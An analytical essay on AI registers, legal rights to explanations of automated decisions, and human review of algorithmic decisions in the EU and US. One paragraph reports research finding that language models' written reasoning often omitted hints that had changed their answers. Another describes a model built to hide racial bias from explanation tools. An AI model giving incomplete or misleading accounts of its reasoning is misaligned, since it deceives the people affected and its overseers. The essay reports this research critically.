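A US agency can list an AI use in its public inventory and still avoid the stricter rules for high-impact uses. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. FedScoop reported that agencies had listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that the agencies judged not to be. In April 2026 agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses or end those uses. Around that time several agencies revised their inventories, with some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label. Individual label changes may have been correct, but the "principal basis" test gives agencies a reason to play down the software's role.

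Under Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act, providers will have to register high-risk systems before selling them or putting them into use. Public authorities will also have to register their use of these systems, but private employers will not. A job applicant may therefore find a ranking tool in the EU database without learning which employers use it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that national registers will still be needed because the database leaves out simple decision rules that authorities use to award or recover benefits.

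### Who uses the registers

Researchers and journalists are the most visible users of these registers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* used the US inventory to calculate that 54% of the Justice Department's listed AI uses support law enforcement. FedScoop found two tools in the same inventory that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. The Dutch interior ministry says its register is mainly for citizens, but that authorities, regulators and researchers increasingly use it.

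Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid* recommends that advisers use the register to look up the algorithm that affected a client and read the official description of its safeguards. The guide is not evidence that advisers do this or that it helps them win cases.

Dutch politicians have used the gaps in the register to put pressure on the government. In 2024 a member of parliament asked why only 5% of AI systems were in it (Tweede Kamer, 2024). Parliament later asked each ministry for a plan to register its high-risk and other important systems, a request the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid acknowledged in its reply. The pressure probably produced more entries, but registering a system does not in itself change how it treats people.

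None of these accounts describes a person who successfully challenged a decision, or a deployer that changed a system, because of a register entry. The investigations of welfare scoring in Rotterdam, Sweden and France relied on code or data that journalists and campaigners had obtained from other sources. This is only weak evidence that registers have no effect, because a lawyer may use an entry to request documents without mentioning the entry publicly. But a government that wants to show that its register helps people would need to collect cases in which it did.

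In March 2026 the British government evaluated how well its records increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Higher trust is not necessarily a sign of success, because a clear description of a poor system should make readers trust that system less.

### Starting point or substitute

The case for registers is that other checks depend on knowing which systems are in use. The Algemene Rekenkamer argues that parliament can steer the government towards responsible use of AI only if it knows how the government uses AI. Even a poor entry can help, because the Dutch audit service could compare the 37 descriptions with the publication standard and identify what was missing.

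Compiling a register can also reveal problems inside an organisation. A city that has to name the person responsible for each algorithm may find that nobody is responsible for the software it bought. But small organisations have less capacity for this work, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted in a 2026 report, which asked the new Dutch government to invest in the register.

Das and colleagues object that a register can offer "visibility without contestability". If an entry records only that an official makes the final decision, the department appears accountable, but an affected person learns nothing about how the official uses the output or how to dispute it. A partial register can also falsely reassure people who take a missing entry to mean that no system is in use.

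These positions are compatible, because a register can help a regulator begin an inquiry and still be of little use to a claimant. The claimant needs to know how the general description applies to her own case. In a letter on automated risk selection, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2026) listed as one safeguard that people can find out about the selection when a decision follows. A register cannot provide this, because its entries describe systems, not individual cases. But the welfare office could say in its decision letter that the software had labelled the application, and link to the register entry. The claimant would then not have to guess which of a city's 69 algorithms had affected her.

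## Explanations given to the affected person

A claimant who learns that software labelled her application will usually want to know why, but can rarely find out for herself. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026), a paper on technology companies' responsibility for harm, points out that rejected job applicants often have no record of which variables the software used, which version of it was running or why they met its threshold for rejection. Several laws require organisations to give reasons. But one decision can have many accurate explanations, and the laws seldom specify which to give.

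### One score and several true explanations

Suppose a welfare office gives a claim 2 points for each missed deadline, 3 points if the software has flagged undeclared income, and 1 point for each recent move. The office investigates claims that score 5 or more. One claimant has one missed deadline, an income flag and one recent move, so her claim scores 6.

The office could send her the full rule:

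score = 2 × missed deadlines + 3 × income flag + 1 × recent moves; investigate at 5 or more

She could then check the sum and see how the office treats everyone else. Dishonest claimants could also learn what to avoid. Alternatively, the office could list what each factor added to her score: 2 for the deadline, 3 for the income flag and 1 for the move.

The office could also give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. Her claim would have scored 4 without the missed deadline and 3 without the income flag, and in either case the office would not have investigated. Without the move it would have scored 5, and the office would still have investigated.

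The first two counterfactuals are both true. She can use the one about the deadline to avoid an investigation next time, and the one about income to identify something she may be able to dispute, for example if the software mistook a loan from her sister for wages. If the office mentioned only the deadline, its explanation would be true, but she might never discover such a mistake.

The contributions also depend on which claim hers is compared with. The figures 2, 3 and 1 come from a comparison with a claim that has no points. Suppose her claim is instead compared with the average claim, which has 1.6 points for deadlines, 0.3 for income and 0.1 for moves. Her missed deadline then adds only 0.4 points and her move adds 0.9, because many claimants miss deadlines and few move.

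Finally, the office could explain the decision instead of the score. It would add the three facts one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and note which fact brings the total to 5 or more. The deadline does so in three of the orders, the income flag in the other three, and the move in none.

| Explanation | Missed deadline | Income flag | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the score | 2 | 3 | 1 |
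| Points above the average claim | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Score without this fact | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Share of responsibility for the decision | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. The move is the second most important fact, the least important fact, or irrelevant, depending on which row the office chooses.

### What the GDPR requires

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR contain the main European duty to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for access. A controller that makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must disclose this and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. It normally has one month to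 answer an access request.

For years scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR included a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Sceptics argued that Articles 13 and 14 concern the general logic of a system, and that only a recital, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the rights together required such an explanation in practice.

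The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing EUR 10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit.

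An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert. He thought the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

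The CJEU required the agency to explain more than it had, but less than the expert wanted. It recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Even when the system is complex, the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

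The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. It did not require controllers to provide one, nor did it specify which to choose if there are several, so the welfare office in the example could probably meet the duty with either of its two counterfactuals.

The Vienna judges had also worried that a company could give a false explanation. The CJEU only partly resolved this concern. CK can check her own data under the general right of access, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment that led to the refusal. But if checking the explanation requires other people's data or trade secrets, she has no automatic right to see them.

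In that case the controller must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. The company therefore no longer makes the final decision on what is secret. However, the Court did not set a test for weighing the interests, and an affected person may have to bring a complaint or lawsuit before anyone weighs them.

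### How national courts have applied the ruling

Two months later, a German regional court ordered a credit agency to state, for each item of a woman's data, what her score would have been without it (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). This method corresponds to the third row of the table. The woman had repeatedly applied for loans of about EUR 2,500 to 3,000, and banks had turned her down, often without giving a reason. She also received EUR 3,000 in damages.

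The Bayreuth judges anticipated a weakness in the method of removing one item at a time to see how the score changes. If a system gives 2 points for missed deadlines no matter how many there are, removing one of two missed deadlines does not change the score, so each appears to have no effect. The agency therefore has to group similar items that make no difference individually and state what the score would be without the whole group.

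In late 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA must explain the score of 85.96% it had given a loan applicant before a bank refused her EUR 5,000 in 2018. SCHUFA had sent her a general list of the types of data it uses and referred to explanations on its website, and the regional data protection authority had accepted this. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain how changes to them would alter it, and say why they help to predict whether someone repays a loan. SCHUFA does not have to reveal its formula.

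The last of these requirements goes beyond explaining the calculation. A claimant can know that her missed deadline changed her score by 2 points without knowing why a missed deadline should count as a sign of error. She needs that information if she objects to the rule itself rather than to how the office applied it.

Some people have received no explanation, because the duty to explain the logic under Article 15 GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions. The CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But LG München II (2025) found no automated decision in its case, and so no duty to explain the scoring. It also allowed the scoring agency to rely on trade secrecy. A welfare office whose staff check every flagged claim could also argue that its decisions are not solely automated.

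Austria's data protection authority ordered two companies to explain their parts in an automated refusal, according to *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025) by noyb, the privacy group that represented the customer. The credit agency KSV1870 had scored him automatically, and an energy supplier had automatically rejected him based on that score. The authority's decision was not final. Requiring both companies to explain suits many systems, because the company that provides a score may not know the threshold, and the company that sets the threshold may not know how the score was calculated.

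In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that general economic statistics used to calculate a credit score are not the applicant's personal data, so he cannot demand them under the general right of access. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules*, the court left open whether the agency must disclose them as part of explaining the logic behind the score. White reports that the Commission's planned GDPR amendments would have narrowed the definition of personal data, but that member states want to keep the existing one.

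### The AI Act and American credit law

Article 86 of the AI Act will give a right to an explanation to some people whom the GDPR leaves out. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems, even if an official is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

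The article does not define those main elements or set a deadline for answering. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. A rejected job applicant could probably learn that the employer used ranking software and that her low rank mattered, but it is less certain that she could learn which parts of her application caused the rank.

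The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists those rules among the postponed parts, so the right probably covers no systems until December 2027.

EU consumer credit law has wording similar to the GDPR's, and according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the GDPR will probably be an important guide to interpreting it. The CJEU's reasoning on the GDPR may therefore also influence what lenders must tell applicants under that law.

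The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. It may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that these requirements also apply when they use complex algorithms.

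Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the welfare rule were a credit score, this approach would produce the second row of the table, with the income flag first and the recent move second.

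American credit applicants receive reasons without going to court, but the reasons can be very short. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The applicant may not be able to tell whether the lender had the wrong address history or had the correct one and counted it against them. The duty covers only credit, not welfare or hiring.

### Explaining models that are too complex to print

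The welfare rule has three terms, but Rotterdam's model had 315 variables, and their effects can depend on each other. Nobody could understand such a model from its formula, so deployers use additional software to produce an explanation.

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. The method SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, adds the inputs one at a time, as in the last row of the table, and averages over the possible orders:

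contribution of an input = average of (output after adding it − output before adding it)

Fifteen inputs have 32,768 possible combinations, so the software often estimates the average from a sample. It also needs a value for each input it has not yet added, and usually takes one from other people's records. The resulting records can describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the explanation then partly reflects the model's output for those records.

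Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the real case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies most like the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation, but they describe the model's behavior only for cases similar to this one, and they can change if the analyst defines "similar" differently.

Counterfactual software looks for the smallest change that would alter the decision. If *x* is the person's data, it searches for

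the *x*′ with the smallest distance from *x* for which the model gives a different decision

Somebody has to define the distance, which measures how large a change is. If one extra year in a job counts as a smaller change than EUR 100 more income, the software will tend to recommend staying in the job. The designer should also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

Researchers have repeatedly found that methods for explaining automated decisions disagree. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods and found that they often differed on which inputs mattered most. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they often encountered such disagreements, and there was no accepted way to resolve them. Dieter Brughmans and colleagues tested 12 counterfactual methods on 40 datasets and reported in 2024 that disagreement was very high.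 Someone choosing among the explanations could include or leave out a particular feature.

A deployer could exploit this freedom to conceal discrimination. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that used race to decide real cases but ignored it in the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then pointed to harmless features. An ordinary deployer is unlikely to build such a model, but it could easily try several explanation methods and send the result it likes best. Requiring it to choose the method before seeing the results would prevent this.

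Language models add a different problem, because they can write a fluent reason for any decision. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether such reasons are complete by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, but the finding is a good reason not to accept a model's own account of why it rejected a job applicant. An employer can get better evidence by changing one fact in the application and running it several times.

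### Whether explanations help people find errors

Most experiments have tested people who use a model's output to make decisions, and the results are not encouraging. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded the participants.

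In an experiment that Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues published in 2024, participants judged people's occupations from short biographies. Software recommended an answer for each biography, and highlighting showed which words it had relied on. The highlighting influenced how fair participants thought the software was and how often they followed its recommendations, but it did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

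An affected person has facts about her case that neither the official nor the model has. If the office shows her a payment, for example, she can recognise it at once as a loan from her sister. The closest large-scale evidence on whether people can find errors in their own records comes from American credit reports. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, 1,001 consumers checked their reports with expert help. About a quarter found errors that could affect their scores, and four in five of those who filed disputes got some change to their report.

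This is evidence for showing people their data, but it is only weak evidence about attribution or counterfactuals. The participants also had help that most people lack. It does suggest that an office should always send the input values with any explanation of how they affected the decision, since a claimant can check little if the explanation names "income" without identifying the payment that was counted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces a similar warning to Edwards and Veale, who argued in 2017 that an accurate attribution is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest or correct anything.

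### What people receive when they ask

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, writes that most people discover an automated decision through the right of access. Jacob Dexe and colleagues (2022) recruited customers of 26 insurance companies in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask how the companies had set their premiums, and many of the answers had gaps. One reason may be that the GDPR's language versions can suggest different duties. The Dutch text calls for useful information, while the Polish text stresses its importance. The CJEU has since held that these meanings complement each other.

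Some answers have been wrong. In 2018, an Austrian asked a credit agency for his data and received three pages and a denial that the agency made automated decisions. He learned during the court case that the agency had given companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good creditworthiness. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in May 2025 the court ordered the agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks. By then he had waited more than six years, and without the lawsuit he would probably never have learned of the scores.

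Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola have pursued such requests furthest. Supported by the organisation Worker Info Exchange, they went to court in Amsterdam to find out how the companies' software managed them. In March 2021 the district court rejected much of what they asked for, but ordered Ola to explain automatic deductions from drivers' pay. The court of appeal largely sided with the drivers in April 2023. It required the companies to explain, among other things, how the software assigned rides, set prices and assessed suspected fraud, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold these explanations.

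The drivers did not get the information immediately after winning in court. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained the deactivation of two drivers' accounts and imposed a penalty of EUR 584,000, after a legal fight that few drivers could have sustained on their own.

In March 2026 the campaign group Privacy International proposed that platforms publish much of this without waiting for requests. Its *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* calls for a public register of every algorithm that affects how a company manages its workers. Each entry would list where the data comes from and how much each input matters, either as an exact weight or as high, medium or low. A company that uses a calculated input, such as a risk score, would also have to explain how it calculates that input, so that it could not hide many kinds of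 data behind one name.

The group accepts that some inputs to AI systems have no description that makes sense to a person. In such cases, the company would have to say so, explain how it built and checks the system, and if necessary publish examples of similar inputs that led to different results. A driver could compare these examples with his own record if the company had also given him that record.

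## Human review and appeal

A driver who learns why software blocked his account still needs someone who can unblock it. Deployers can have an official check the software's output before a decision takes effect, or reconsider the decision if the affected person challenges it. European law treats these two kinds of review differently and specifies little about how thorough either must be.

### What Article 22 forbids

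Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. A controller may fully automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

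Article 22 does not apply when an official genuinely makes the decision before it takes effect. Human review afterwards is only a safeguard for automated decisions that one of the article's exceptions already permits, so a company that no exception covers cannot make an automated decision lawful by offering an appeal.

### When a score counts as the decision

OQ, the woman in the case, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions.

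If the judges had accepted that only the lender made a decision, OQ might have had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU prevented this by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

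SCHUFA therefore needed an exception for the scoring itself. The German judges doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant statute regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court, according to its press release on the ruling, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

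The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do, so they did not have to say what would happen if banks refused 60% of applicants with low scores instead of nearly all of them. Even a refusal rate of 97% could mean either that the bank's staff never open the files or that they read every one carefully and usually agree with the score.

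### What the law leaves open about a review

Article 14 of the AI Act, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on what software recommends), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

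A deployer could formally meet all of these requirements with overseers who never notice a mistake, because neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors they catch. Article 14's only numerical requirement is that two people separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

European regulators' 2018 guidance on the GDPR is a little more concrete. It calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data, and it rules out review that is only a "token gesture". The table compares these rules with the questions a deployer must answer when setting up a review.

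| | What the rules say | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Nothing specific | How many cases one person may handle in an hour |
| Information | The reviewer can interpret the output and considers all relevant data | Whether the reviewer must read the original documents or hear the person |
| Authority | The reviewer can change the outcome | Whether someone who needs a manager's approval to do so has enough authority |
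| Disagreement | The reviewer can disregard the output | Whether someone who never does so is reviewing anything |

Time is the easiest of these to measure. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a program called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors had full authority to approve the requests. Cigna replied that the program sped up payment for routine procedures and that patients had already received the treatment.

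Hardly anyone would call 1.2 seconds a review, but more ordinary workloads are harder to judge. A welfare official who must clear 200 flagged claims in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. That may be enough time to notice a missing document, but probably not to find out that the software counted a loan as wages.

### The fine on Uber

The Dutch authority did not have to answer these questions when it fined Uber EUR 824,990,000, because it found no human involvement in the deactivations. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

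The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The EDPB adds that Uber has since stopped the violations.

*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) reported that Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, including taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said in a statement that drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next" and that a computer should not make such serious decisions on its own.

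Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivation, although the authority found that it had done so for low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out every driver the software suspended over suspected fraud. The authority also set the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, not per driver. Logs could help settle whether permanent deactivations were automated, if they show who opened each driver's file and what that person did before the account closed.

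According to the EDPB, Uber had appealed by October 2026 and no court had given a final ruling. Sterling reported that PersonalData.io, a digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter about deactivations than the GDPR. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Platforms must also protect staff from dismissal or discipline for overseeing their automated systems, which makes it safer for a reviewer to overrule the software. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

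On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that choose to take part will examine how employers using automated screening tools comply with Article 22 and the related right of access.

Ranking software will be a difficult case. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads only the 20 applications that the software ranks highest. Nobody looks at the other 480. The employer may describe the process as human decision-making because a person chose whom to interview. But the software's ranking was the only assessment of an applicant in 300th place, and the reasoning in *OQ v Land Hessen* suggests that the ranking could count as the decision.

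### Whether reviewers catch errors and bias

Most of the evidence on reviewers comes from experiments, and much of it is discouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) examined hiring and lending in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants in 12 pairs.

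The applicants were more than 500 members of the public who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" one used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" one used neither. Some professionals saw the generic model's recommendations, some saw the fair model's, and the rest chose unaided. Those with the generic model also read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

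The warning did not prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without a model, they tended to favour women. They stopped doing so when they used the fair model, and discriminated against women when they used the generic one. The fair model did not reduce their bias based on nationality.

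The professionals often overruled the software, but not in a way that removed its bias. Even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their pay depended on how the chosen applicant performed, and most of them would have earned more by always following the recommendation.

In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, recommends such guidance, continuous monitoring, and data showing decision-makers their own possible biases.

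The experiment was simpler than real hiring. Participants earned only a few euros, saw six facts about each applicant and could not interview anyone. The researchers deliberately gave the models the same facts as the professionals, so reviewers had no extra information to help them correct a mistake.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 participants chose three candidates to interview from a list of five, four of whom were equally qualified. Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI was severely biased towards one race, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

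Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

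Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In one of the earlier experiments, participants followed negative advice more often when it concerned someone from a group that is often stereotyped, but the civil servants did not show this pattern.

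The most encouraging evidence comes from a system in daily use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who take calls about suspected child neglect see a risk score for the family and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them which were wrong.

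Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later compared the staff's decisions with those the software would have made alone. The software alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and the staff reduced it to 9%. Unlike the professionals in the European experiment, these staff had information that the software lacked, including what the caller had just told them. A reviewer who sees only the software's inputs can contribute much less.

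### The debate about relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make risky algorithms acceptable. He examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore do harm by justifying the use of faulty software and shifting blame for its errors from the agency and the provider to the official who confirmed the result.

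Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject the system. An agency that could not show that its reviewers caught errors would have to do without the software or find another safeguard.

Some reviewers do catch errors, as in Allegheny County. In a case study of lending, the German internet research institute HIIG similarly concludes that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. For example, a model might rate a self-employed applicant with an irregular income as unreliable, while a lender who has read her contracts might consider her creditworthy. These examples are consistent with Green's demand for evidence in each case, and they show that an agency could sometimes provide it.

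Others value review for reasons besides accuracy. An official can listen to a claimant, accept a document that the form had no field for, and take responsibility for the decision. Administrative law protected the right to a hearing long before anyone measured whether hearings reduced errors. But this argument supports review only when the official hears the claimant, not when staff confirm the system's label without contacting anyone.

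A more practical objection is that a small city can hardly afford to run an experiment before it buys each program. It could use tests from the provider or from other cities, but a reviewer who handled 20 cases a day in the test may perform worse with 200.

People on both sides of the debate over human oversight favour testing the reviewers. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine accept that oversight can work, but found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of the algorithm. They want the AI Act to make tests of human oversight compulsory. The evidence so far probably best supports this position, because reviewers' performance varies so much between settings that a deployer cannot assume its own staff will catch errors.

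### What a 2% override rate can mean

Many deployers already have figures for the override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change. This rate seems to measure oversight. Suppose that in each of two welfare offices, software recommends refusing 1,000 claims and the reviewer overrules 20, a rate of 2%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to refuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
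| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 18 | 16 |
| Correct recommendations overruled | 2 | 4 |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 90% | 8% |
| Claimants wrongly refused after review | 2 | 184 |

An office with accurate software and an attentive reviewer could report the same override rate as an office with poor software and a reviewer who confirms nearly everything. If the managers do not know how many recommendations were wrong, they cannot tell from that rate whether the review is working.

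A high override rate is no more informative than a low one. The professionals in the European experiment went against strong recommendations almost half the time, but this did not remove the bias. Requiring recruiters to meet a minimum override rate would also encourage them to overrule correct recommendations at random.

To tell the two offices apart, each can slip cases with known errors into the reviewer's queue. Staff prepare 50 files in which the recommendation to refuse is definitely wrong, for instance because the software has counted a loan as income. The reviewer in Office A catches 45 of them, and the reviewer in Office B catches 4. A second official then checks the 20 real overrides in each office to see how many were justified. The office can now estimate how many errors the software made:

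wrong recommendations = justified overrides ÷ share of planted errors caught

Office A: 18 ÷ 0.90 = 20

Office B: 16 ÷ 0.08 = 200

With only 50 test files, the Office B reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%, which would mean between about 85 and 500 wrong recommendations. Even about 85 would be far more than Office A's figure, so the test is precise enough to show which office has a problem.

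Airports have used this method for years, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and records whether the screener notices. The images also give screeners practice at spotting something they rarely see, which matters because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As decision software improves, reviewers see fewer errors and become more likely to miss those that remain.

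The result also depends on how the office prepares the files. If half the files in the queue contain planted errors, the reviewer will be unusually alert and the catch rate will be higher than in normal work. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and the test cannot measure how well reviewers catch mistakes that its designers never thought of. The office should use invented claimants and remove the test files before anyone sends a letter. It should also tell staff that it runs such tests and, if the catch rate is low, consider whether the reviewer had too little time before blaming the reviewer.

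Instead of planting errors, an office can have a second official decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the software's recommendations. If this official would have granted 20% of the claims that the software recommended refusing, and the regular reviewer granted only 2%, the office has reason to suspect that the reviewer is deferring to the software. This method takes more staff time, and the second official can also be wrong, but it can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected.

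### Appeals after the decision

An appeal can correct mistakes that the reviewer missed, but the affected person has to start it. When a Dutch city refuses a benefit, the claimant normally has six weeks to object. The city then reconsiders the decision and usually has to answer within six weeks, or twelve if it consults an advisory committee. If she loses, she can go to court. At each stage, she needs to know which fact was wrong and have some evidence, so her chances depend heavily on the explanation and data she has received.

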